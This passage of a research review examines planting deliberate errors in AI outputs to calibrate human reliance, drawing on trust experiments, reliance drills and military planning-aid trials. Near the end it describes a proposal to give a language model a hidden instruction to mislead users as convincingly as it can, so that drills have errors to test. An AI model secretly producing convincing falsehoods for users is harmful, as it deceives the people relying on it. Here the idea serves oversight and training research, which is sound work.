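The last column shows the average winnings per attempt, so it applies to someone who doesn't mind risk. People who saw more failures bid less, and both decreases were statistically significant. But bids fell by only six cents, while the tool's record would justify a fall of 20 cents. Someone who gave their earlier opinion of AI as much weight as 23 demonstrations would lower their bid by about as little. Bids for the tool with the best record were also the furthest below the last column. That looks like underreliance, though participants may have doubted their own prompts more than they doubted the tool.

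Anthis and colleagues withheld the results of these attempts until the end of the study, so nobody experienced a new error rate after the demonstrations. The lower bids were therefore a reasonable response to a worse record, and they do not show that people carry a false expectation over to a better tool. The study also did not measure checking, because participants chose whether to use the tool, whereas the officer has to decide what to do with a plan already on her desk.

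Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Participants who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw failures on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error was about two cents either way, so the kind of failure might still matter as much as two extra failures did. Other results suggested an effect. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI in general more, and among people who saw five failures, those who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less if the failures were on easy diagrams. Planting elementary mistakes in front of novices might therefore put them off more than the injection rate alone would suggest.

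An exercise meant to improve people's judgement about AI can simply make them use it less. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports a study of 234 people that tested whether debugging an AI system would teach them when to rely on it. They relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately. One possible reason the paper gives is that the exercise showed them the system's weaknesses early on.

### When the aid improves after a bad start

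Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether trust follows a change in an aid's reliability, like the one the officer meets when she leaves the course. Their 80 participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue pixels, with a true split of 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer, and participants learned the correct one after every trial. For one group, the assistant was right half the time in the first block of 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points with each block until it was always right in the sixth. The other group had the same blocks in reverse order.

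Both groups therefore worked with an assistant that was right 75 per cent of the time overall. Yet those who started with the reliable version trusted the assistant more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in accuracy, even with feedback after every answer. By the last block, people whose assistant had become perfect still tended to trust it less than the other group trusted an assistant that was no better than chance.

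Their decisions responded more to the assistant's reliability than their ratings did. In both groups, accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, as it would if people kept taking much of its advice on a task that was nearly impossible alone. Accuracy changed less in the group with the bad start, which suggests that this group relied on the assistant less. Holland and Neyedli inferred this from accuracy and did not measure reliance directly.

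In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships on a map and accept or reject an automated recommendation for each decision. After learning the right answer, the students gave a numerical estimate of the chance that the next recommendation would be correct. In one experiment the aid was 90 per cent reliable for the first 40 decisions, 30, 50 or 70 per cent reliable for the next 40, and 90 per cent reliable for the last 80. Students who had been through the drop gave lower estimates even after the aid was 90 per cent reliable again.

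This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the distortion that worries trainers. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, add that the experimenters had told these students at the start that the aid's record was 90 per cent, so a correct figure given in advance did not prevent the effect. But the students had some reason for caution, because the aid had become worse without warning and might do so again. An officer who knows her instructors planted the errors has no such reason, and the experimenters in these studies never told people that the errors were planted.

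Strickland and colleagues also used data from 240 students to compare several models of how the estimates changed. In the model that fitted best overall, a person keeps two running estimates of the aid's reliability. Each estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, typically 1 to 4 per cent for the slow one and 10 to 45 per cent for the fast one. The person uses the slow estimate unless the two differ widely, usually by around 30 percentage points, which suggests that something has changed.

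If the officer learned like this, she would leave the forty-plan course expecting an error rate of 21.4 per cent, as before. She would then need 54 plans at headquarters to expect a rate below 5 per cent if her slow rate were 3 per cent, and about 160 if it were 1 per cent, compared with 173 for the ideal learner. Once she had settled at the true rate, a single bad plan would make her expect an error in roughly one plan in three, but only until the next good plan brought the two estimates closer together. These figures use averages across people who differed widely. For some students, a model with no learning fitted best.

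*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two older experiments with more encouraging results. In a simulated X-ray task, Pop and colleagues changed an aid's reliability from 60 or 100 per cent to 80, and people adjusted their estimates. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a warehouse task that their aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, when it was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. People told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 were about right. So a stated figure influences people, but a true one may leave them too pessimistic. An instructor could correct for that by overstating the planner's record, but the staff would then have good reason to ignore the next figure they heard.

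Outside the laboratory, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, studied logistics workers whose algorithm temporarily malfunctioned. The workers relied on it less, and their reliance did not fully recover even after it was working again. One benefit was that workers who had relied on it heavily began to put more effort into evaluating its recommendations.

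Distrust may also spread to other work. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who ended one task believing the AI was ten percentage points more accurate began the next, unrelated task believing it was three points more accurate. If the same proportion held for the officer, learning to overestimate the AI's error rate by 20 points on convoy plans would add about six points to the error rate she expects when it drafts her reports, enough to push her over a checking threshold of 5 per cent.

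A lasting change in trust matters to the extent that people act on it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose a patient, then showed them an AI's diagnosis and let them change their minds. When the doctors disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. When the AI was right, they kept their own answer 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. The doctors were not randomly assigned a level of trust, so other differences between them could explain part of this. But distrust of the size these experiments produce is not harmless, because it goes with rejecting many correct diagnoses.

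### From a good aid to a bad one

A course with too few errors carries the opposite risk. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. For some of them, the advice was right 80 per cent of the time in the first 20 trials and 20 per cent in the last ten. Their share of good moves fell from 70 per cent to 21 per cent in the first five trials after the change, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. It recovered only to 33 per cent in the last five trials. The moves they picked before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from following the AI.

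A drop from 80 to 20 per cent is much sharper than any the officer is likely to see, and she would need some way to find out that the plans had become bad. Even so, after ten trials people had only partly stopped taking the advice, though they had every reason to stop.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* trained people at one error rate and tested them at another. In the version with feedback, 123 students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On a fifth question, the AI argued against every student's first answer and was right for about half of them. Students adopted the AI's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong.

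The results for the first two groups are more interesting when split by whether the final advice was correct. The figures for correct advice can be calculated from the reported totals.

| Record in the first four questions | Adopted false advice | Adopted true advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Right half the time | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |

Two errors in four conversations seem to have made people reject more bad advice without rejecting much more good advice, as a trainer would want. But the numbers are too small to rely on, and a formal test showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of advice. The final question was also the one each student had been least confident about, so they had little reason to stick to their own answer. A single final question also cannot show how quickly the training's effect wears off.

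### Early errors and late ones

Instructors must decide when to plant errors as well as how many to plant. Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, found that a large error soon after people began using an algorithm caused a substantial and lasting fall in reliance. The same kind of error after long use had a smaller, temporary effect. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases with AI advice. Early errors reduced both trust and reliance, while late ones reduced only trust. Reliance recovered even after early errors, unlike in Kim and colleagues' study.

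*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict both. In the study, 364 people saw 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made at most one mistake, which was to mark a harmless image as dangerous. Trust averaged 3.01 out of 5 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, and the effect was clear only among people asked to imagine they were military operators.

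The timing of the trust ratings explains most of the contradiction. Freel and colleagues asked for one rating, after the final image. People who saw the mistake first had 13 correct answers after it in which to regain trust, while people who saw it last had none. A fair comparison would collect each rating the same number of cases after the mistake.

These results suggest that planted errors belong near the start of a course if the aim is lasting caution. The Berlin students who met a single early failure kept checking for the whole session. A run of sound plans at the end would then let exaggerated expectations fade before the officer leaves. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could use such sequences to manipulate trust, so the instructor should tell trainees the order and the reason for it. But timing may matter less for the officer than for participants in these studies, because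 she can change any part of a plan. Kim and colleagues found that timing no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

### The reliance drill

What people learn in a course may fade after it ends. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their ordinary work instead. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and sees whether the user notices. Hunter and colleagues use simulated phishing as a model for how firms might run drills themselves or buy them as a service.

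Their definition of overreliance is narrower than usual. It covers only cases where a user follows the AI's advice on a problem the user would have solved better alone. The organisation therefore needs to know how well its staff do without the AI before it can interpret a drill.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Decide what kind of error to plant. It should be hard enough to notice that it tests the user, but serious enough that missing it matters. Where speed counts as well as accuracy, managers have to judge how bad a quick answer must be before it is worse than a slow human one.
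2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during real work is more realistic, while one in a separate training environment is safer. Hunter and colleagues rule out drills on live systems for nuclear command, and they would also keep military drills in training environments.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for harm, including errors that reached someone, anxious staff, and people who have become too sceptical or have switched to unmonitored AI tools.
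5. Correct overreliance, starting with a warning and moving on to a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change the job or withdraw the AI.

Their main example is a clinic where an AI drafts replies to patients' emails and doctors edit or send them. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tried to send it, the system would block the email and point out the mistake. Doctors could suspend the drills when a message was urgent.

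### One altered email in a thousand

If the AI makes a real mistake in 1 per cent of its drafts, planting errors at this rate raises the total only to about 1.1 per cent, so base-rate distortion is a minor worry. But if real mistakes are as rare as planted ones, half of the errors doctors find will be drills, and if real mistakes occur once in 10,000 drafts, ten in eleven will be. Doctors could then come to assume that an error is a drill, as airport screeners may assume that a bomb is planted.

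The low rate also means that the drill takes a long time to measure how well one person catches errors. A doctor who handles 50 emails a day sees a planted error about once every 20 working days, or 11 times in a 220-day working year. If she misses three of the 11, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true miss rate runs from 6 to 61 per cent. Baggage screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 planted targets each, and the doctor would need about nine years to see that many.

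Hunter and colleagues would flag a user as potentially overreliant after a single failure. But a careful doctor who misses only one planted error in ten has a 69 per cent chance of at least one failure in a year. A doctor who misses half is almost certain to fail at least once, but many of her more careful colleagues will too, so a manager can learn little from one failure about which of them needs a course. A warning does little harm and may be fair after one failure, but anything that affects a doctor's career needs far more evidence.

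At the same rate, a whole clinic of 200 doctors who each handle 50 emails a day would run ten drills a day, or about 200 a month. If the doctors miss 30 per cent of the planted errors, the month's estimate has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. Managers could learn within weeks whether staff miss a third of the errors or two-thirds, and whether a new layout for the drafts has helped. They could do this without naming anyone, which would also make the drills less frightening.

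Such rare errors probably teach individuals little about what to look for, but they might still make doctors more careful if failing a drill has consequences. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and always finds the error, checking a thousand drafts takes a little over eight hours. A doctor who cared only about her own time would then find checking worthwhile if failing a drill meant losing at least about a working day, for example to a compulsory course. Most doctors also care about their patients, which is a better reason to check. A heavy penalty could make doctors check every draft even when the AI's real error rate doesn't justify the time.

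### Underreliance and the debriefing

Hunter and colleagues recognise that people may overcorrect after a drill and start rejecting good advice, so they propose debriefing users afterwards. In the medical example, the debrief would explain that AI systems make mistakes but can also offer insights and identify illnesses that a doctor might overlook, so doctors should neither ignore them nor trust them blindly.

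This is sensible, and a doctor who learns that a mistake was planted can also stop counting it as evidence about the AI. But she can't work out how often to expect an error from advice to be neither too trusting nor too sceptical. A better debriefing would include the latest figures, such as how many real mistakes an audit found in the last 10,000 drafts and how many the drills had added. A correct figure did not protect the students in Hutchinson's experiment, though, so the clinic should check whether the debriefing works.

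To check whether a drill makes doctors too distrustful of sound drafts, the clinic would have to record how they treat those drafts. Liu's reanalysis includes a study in which 244 people judged works of art with AI advice, and those who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. The same pattern was weaker among 223 participants in a dermatology study. The clinic could compare how long doctors spend on unaltered drafts before and after a drill, and have an expert judge whether a sample of their changes was needed.

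### The trial that Hunter and colleagues proposed

Hunter and colleagues described an experiment to test drills but did not report any results from them. About 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two answers deliberately made wrong. Before continuing, the third group would hear how they had done on the altered questions, which would not count towards their score.

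That is an injection rate of 1 to 4 per cent, or 10 to 40 times the rate in the clinic. A good result would show that one or two planted errors with immediate feedback can help within an hour, but it would not show that one a month helps or that the benefit lasts until the next day. With 50 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of a little over half a standard deviation or more.

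Hunter and colleagues would test whether the drill causes underreliance by comparing the overall scores of the two groups with AI advice, but an overall score can hide underreliance. Suppose the AI is right on 90 questions and wrong on ten, and the drill leads students to reject three more of the wrong answers and three more of the right ones. If they replace each of those wrong answers with the correct one and each of those right answers with a mistake, their total stays the same, even though they have become more suspicious of good advice. Reporting scores separately for the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong would reveal this without further testing.

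Hunter and colleagues suggest an optional fourth group that would see the altered answers without feedback, to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of being told about them. To learn how often to plant errors, the researchers would also need groups that see them at different rates and are then tested on the same unaltered advice. For example, some students could see one altered answer in 50 and others ten in 50, followed by several hundred questions at the AI's normal error rate. The trial could then measure how many more errors the second group catches and how long its members keep rejecting good answers.

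## Designing a course for military planning staff

To match training to real use, instructors have to know how often the planning aid is wrong. The examples so far have assumed an error rate of 1 per cent. In published tests of military planning aids, between 3 per cent and nearly all of the outputs were faulty, depending on the task and on what the assessors counted as a fault. A headquarters can still estimate the rate for its own aid and build a course around it. The three-phase schedule below is an inference from experiments on students, screeners, pilots and office workers, and nobody has tested it on planning staff.

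### What the trials report

The US Air Force has published some figures from a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build AI tools for one step in managing an air battle, and military staff try the tools in a simulation.

In the July 2025 trial, the tools chose weapons for targets. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, said the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error", according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He added that fixing one algorithm would have raised the share of one company's recommendations that were valid from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*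 (2025). The AI tools produced ten courses of action (possible ways to carry out a mission) in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI-generated options would not have worked, and Claude described the mistakes as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example in which a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather.

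The next trial, in September 2025, had the best published result. In the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for human staff. Henley gives no figure for the other tools and doesn't say how many courses of action the assessors judged. The phrase "commensurate with human error" is also of little use to an instructor, because the human result shows that planners can be wrong about half the time.

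The 97 per cent figure was measured under favourable conditions. Ohlund reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read them. The organisers gave the human planners an hour for deliberately unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. A headquarters with untidy data should probably expect its aid to be wrong more than 3 per cent of the time.

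Errors can also build up when one tool feeds another. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the Air Force joined three AI functions in May 2026. One identified objects, the next matched them with suitable forces, and the last generated courses of action. If each were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only about 91 per cent of the time. Ohlund reported faster decisions but gave no error rate. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later trial, doesn't give one either.

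Language models do much worse at mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. An AI judge marked the models' briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62 per cent of them. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer something no document stated. Briefs also contained three to five serious mistakes on average, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so the results don't show whether an experienced staff would have done better.

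### Why one aid has several error rates

The models in *MA-Bench* made at least one serious mistake in nearly every brief. Yet much older models, including GPT-4o, scored above 93 per cent in most categories of *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine and rules of engagement. Applying a clear rule is easier than finding what matters in a dozen documents. An officer may use the same language model for both tasks on the same morning, so a single error rate would not describe the model's reliability.

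Assessors also disagree about what counts as an error. Four qualified planners marked the same 190 items for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues and split two against two on 26. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A plan can be valid and still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the September 2025 trial, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

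The marking scheme also affects how often an aid appears to fail. In *WARBENCH* (2026), AI judges decided whether military decisions complied with the laws of war. With a checklist from military lawyers, they matched the experts' verdicts in 88.9 per cent of cases and wrongly judged 6.2 per cent of lawful decisions unlawful. Without it, they matched in 71.1 per cent of cases and wrongly judged 20 per cent of lawful decisions unlawful. The test had only 27 cases, but if those rates held, an aid that never broke the law would seem to break it about 6 per cent of the time with the checklist and 20 per cent without it.

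Software updates make any estimate of a tool's error rate out of date. The correction Ohlund described would have cut one tool's error rate from about 30 per cent to less than 10. A new version could also fail in a new way. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that a content filter stopped one model mid-sentence, with no explanation, in every brief on one of the ten crises and in four out of five on another.

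A headquarters therefore needs its own audit, for one task and one version of the software. If experts check 100 convoy plans and find three wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. That range includes 5 per cent, the rate above which checking every plan is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies the effort of twenty checks. If the experts instead checked 500 plans and found 15 wrong, the range would narrow to about 1.7 to 4.9 per cent, but the work would take more than 330 hours at forty minutes a plan. Instructors should tell trainees the range as well as the best estimate.

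Planting errors in one brief out of five would make an aid that is wrong in most of its outputs look better than it is. Staff should check every brief from such an aid, and instructors can teach with its real mistakes. The schedule below is for a narrower and more reliable aid such as the convoy planner, which had an error rate of about 1 per cent in an audit.

### Pilots choosing between a person and an AI

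Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, tested how military personnel respond to a stated error rate. Thirty-seven student pilots and 37 operational airmen took part in a simulated attack on ground targets near friendly troops. In each of 64 trials, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone supplied conflicting aerial images of the target. The screen showed each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and participants had five seconds to choose an image.

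| Stated reliability | Students who followed the controller | Operational airmen who followed the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controller higher | 76% of choices | 89% of choices |
| Both equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

Both groups paid attention to the reliability figures, but the operational airmen did not go by them alone. They followed the controller in 28 per cent of the trials where the AI had the better figure, and they clearly preferred the controller when the figures were equal. The students leaned the same way, but not reliably, and the difference between the groups could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08).

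This study provides no evidence about planted errors because nobody in it saw either source succeed or fail. It does suggest that some experienced staff will arrive already inclined to trust a colleague over an AI. Several days of planted AI failures could reinforce that preference, which the record doesn't justify. Instructors could reduce this risk by including some plans from human staff that contain typical human mistakes.

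### A drill in a simulated operations room

Relying too much on an automated system has killed people. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The paper calls this strong automation bias, in which people follow an aid despite knowing of evidence against it. In the weak form, people never look at the evidence. Planted errors can give staff a reason to check the evidence, but the Patriot crews also needed practice in acting on it under time pressure, with the authority to overrule the system.

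Hunter and colleagues outline a reliance drill for military work of this kind. An AI system analyses satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance, and alerts an operator to possible threats. During the drill it makes errors that range from slightly overstating a harmless signal to mistakes that could cause deaths. The operator has to find the errors by comparing the AI's conclusions with the other data. If many operators miss the same kind of error, commanders might introduce a checklist.

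Because the drill would take place only in a training environment, Hunter and colleagues suggest long sessions, so that operators have to stay vigilant as they would on a real shift. This should make the drill more realistic, though operators will still know they are in training. After the drill, investigators would tell operators about mental health services. In the medical version, investigators also check whether users have become too sceptical, and a military drill should include the same check.

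Hunter and colleagues propose producing errors quickly by giving a language model a hidden instruction to mislead the user as convincingly as it can. This would produce polished falsehoods, but most of the failures in *MA-Bench* were gaps. A keyword count classed 60 per cent of the unmet requirements as outright omissions and under 2 per cent as incorrect or unsupported content. In one case, the source documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". Staff trained on convincing falsehoods might not notice that omission, so the aid's own past failures make better teaching material.

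Official guidance on how often to stage AI failures seems to be scarce. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*, the US Air Force intends to give all its airmen a baseline of AI literacy, and that training would be a natural place for such guidance. Exercise staff could insert faulty AI recommendations by hand, a practice known as white carding. Staff in the DASH simulations used it to add airfield closures and delays because the simulations could not fully model the weather.

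### A schedule in three phases

The numbers below are for a class of twenty officers who each review ten plans a day.

| Phase | Plans per officer | Plans with a planted error | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense practice | 30, over three days | 10 | Recognise each kind of failure and act on it |
| Realistic practice | 50, over five days | 1 in 100, chosen at random | Learn how much checking ordinary work needs |
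| Later drills | 10, on one day every three months | 0 to 2, averaging 1 | Keep the skill alive and test the group |

**Dense practice.** Suppose the audit has found that the planner fails in five ways: it copies a figure wrongly, follows the older of two conflicting documents, treats an unconfirmed report as fact, leaves out a factor such as the weather, or fails to flag a weak bridge. Officers see each kind of failure twice, mixed in with twenty sound plans, and learn after every plan whether they were right. They must also correct or reject the bad plans, sometimes under a time limit.

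Two examples of each kind is a guess based on the Berlin simulations, where missing two faults helped students notice the next one but did not help them catch false diagnoses. Noticing that a plan omits the weather is probably harder than checking a few readings, so instructors should add examples of any failure that many officers miss the second time. They should also vary the examples, because the pilots who practised varied failures coped much better with a new emergency than those who practised a fixed set.

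Before the first plan, the instructors tell the officers that they have planted errors in a third of the training plans, and that the audit found errors in about one in a hundred plans at work. The weakest point of this phase is that the officers may still not behave as if errors are rare at work. In the earlier experiments, giving people the correct figures alone often failed to change their behaviour, though telling them that the errors are planted might work better.

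**Realistic practice.** The officers now review plans with errors at the audited rate. The software randomly decides whether to insert an error in each plan, so neither the officers nor the instructors know how many there will be. At 1 per cent, nine days in ten contain no planted error, and 60 per cent of the officers see none in all fifty plans. Instructors therefore don't need to schedule error-free sessions. If the aid were wrong 10 per cent of the time, about a third of the days would be free of errors.

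The officers should again hear after each plan whether it was sound, because people who never find out may go on distrusting a good aid. It is hard to say whether fifty plans are enough. An ideal learner who ignored the announcement would leave dense practice expecting errors in 34 per cent of plans, and fifty realistic plans would lower that only to 14 per cent. Someone who learned like the average student in Strickland's ship-classification data would end up expecting errors in 8 to 21 per cent. If people judge from roughly the last four dozen cases, as Wolfe and Van Wert estimated, little of the old expectation would remain. Instructors could give more plans to officers whose estimates stay high.

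This phase may also undo some of the benefit of dense practice, because it moves the officer from frequent signals to rare ones, the change that produced the steepest fall in detections in Colquhoun and Baddeley's experiment. Ideally the officer would lose the suspicion from the first three days and keep the skill. None of the experiments described here followed people through both phases to see if that happens.

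After the initial training, the officers spend a day every three months reviewing old plans on a training copy of the software. They know that only some of these days include planted errors. The three-month interval is a guess based on the phishing programme whose benefit faded between four and six months after training, and the benefit may fade at a different rate in convoy planning. Planted errors never enter a live plan, so they cannot send a convoy over a weak bridge. This also means the drills show only how officers behave when they know they are training.

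Officers should have an extra session after a software update. If an audit of the new version finds a kind of failure they have never seen, they need to see a few examples straight away and learn the new error rate.

### What to record

Instructors should record how often each officer accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice, how long the officer spends checking, and what the officer estimates the AI's error rate to be. Because the AI may get the fuel right and the route wrong, instructors should score each part of a plan separately where they can.

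To score officers, instructors must know which plans are sound. The planners in *MA-Bench* often disagreed, so at least three experts should review each plan independently, and instructors should score only the plans on which all the reviewers agree. Otherwise, an officer could lose marks for objecting to a fault that the instructors had overlooked. Instructors can still use the disputed plans for discussion.

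Each phase of the course is suited to measuring different things. The table shows how much evidence a class of twenty provides. The margins of error would be somewhat wider if some officers were much better than others.

| | Dense practice | Realistic practice | One year of drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans judged | 200 | about 10 | about 80 |
| Margin of error if the class accepts 30% of them | ±6 points | ±28 points | ±10 points |
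| Sound plans judged | 400 | about 990 | about 720 |
| Margin of error if the class rejects 3% of them | ±1.7 points | ±1.1 points | ±1.2 points |

Practice with a realistic error rate can show whether the class objects to too many sound plans, but it includes too few errors to measure well how many the class would miss. Practice with frequent errors measures misses well, but in officers who expect an error in every third plan. Even the drills provide only about four planted errors per officer per year, which is too few to judge anyone individually, so commanders should keep the results out of personnel files.

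Instructors should time the officers only on sound plans, because a bad plan should take longer to check. Officers can open a source table without taking it in, so after each plan the software could ask them for one figure from the table, such as a bridge's weight limit.

Instructors can ask the officer how many of the next hundred real plans she expects to be wrong. They should ask before the course, after each phase and at every drill. Her answers and checking times together help identify the problem. If she answers "twenty", she has not accepted what the instructors told her about the planted errors. If she answers "one" and still spends forty minutes on every plan, she may have kept a habit she no longer believes in, or she may think the stakes justify it. Repeating the error rate would help only in the first case.

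### Does realistic practice waste exercise time?

A commander might object to spending five days on plans that are nearly all sound. The usual reply is that distrusting a good aid also takes time. The earlier calculation can test this, again supposing that avoiding an error is worth twenty checks. An officer who left after dense practice and assumed its error rate was typical would check needlessly for 235 plans, at a net loss of about 125 hours. Distrust can also lead to worse plans. In the September 2025 trial, a commander who used the staff's courses of action instead of the best tool's would have had options that were 48 per cent valid rather than 97 per cent, though the staff would presumably do better on familiar problems.

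But realistic practice may not save those 125 hours. If the officer learns as much from each plan in class as from one at headquarters, fifty plans in class spare her fifty needless checks later. That saves about 27 hours, but the practice takes 40. The commander is right unless the officer learns faster in class than on the job. She might, because at headquarters she seldom hears that a plan was sound. The instructors also have to prepare the material. If three experts each spend forty minutes on each of seventy sound plans, that takes 140 hours, or seven hours per officer in a class of twenty, though later classes can reuse the plans until the software changes.

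Moving most of this phase to the officer's first week at headquarters takes fewer resources. She reviews fifty real plans, and a colleague checks each one before it goes out and tells her whether she was right. The error rate is then the operational one, and nobody plants errors in live plans. The colleague's checks take about 33 hours, but they can double as the audit that the headquarters needs anyway. Ten new officers would supply the 500 checked plans needed for a reasonably precise estimate of the error rate. However, an officer who knows a colleague will check her work may check less herself, just as Lain's employees may have felt protected by their training page.

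The case for practice at a realistic error rate also depends on the stakes. If a missed error does as much harm as the time lost to 200 checks, an officer who overestimates how often the planner is wrong wastes no effort, and a week of sound plans could teach her to stop checking when she shouldn't. For convoys that cross weak bridges, instructors would do better to use the time for more kinds of failure and more frequent drills. For routine supply runs, where a mistake means a late delivery, they could keep practice with frequent planted errors short and focus on showing officers how rarely the planner is wrong.
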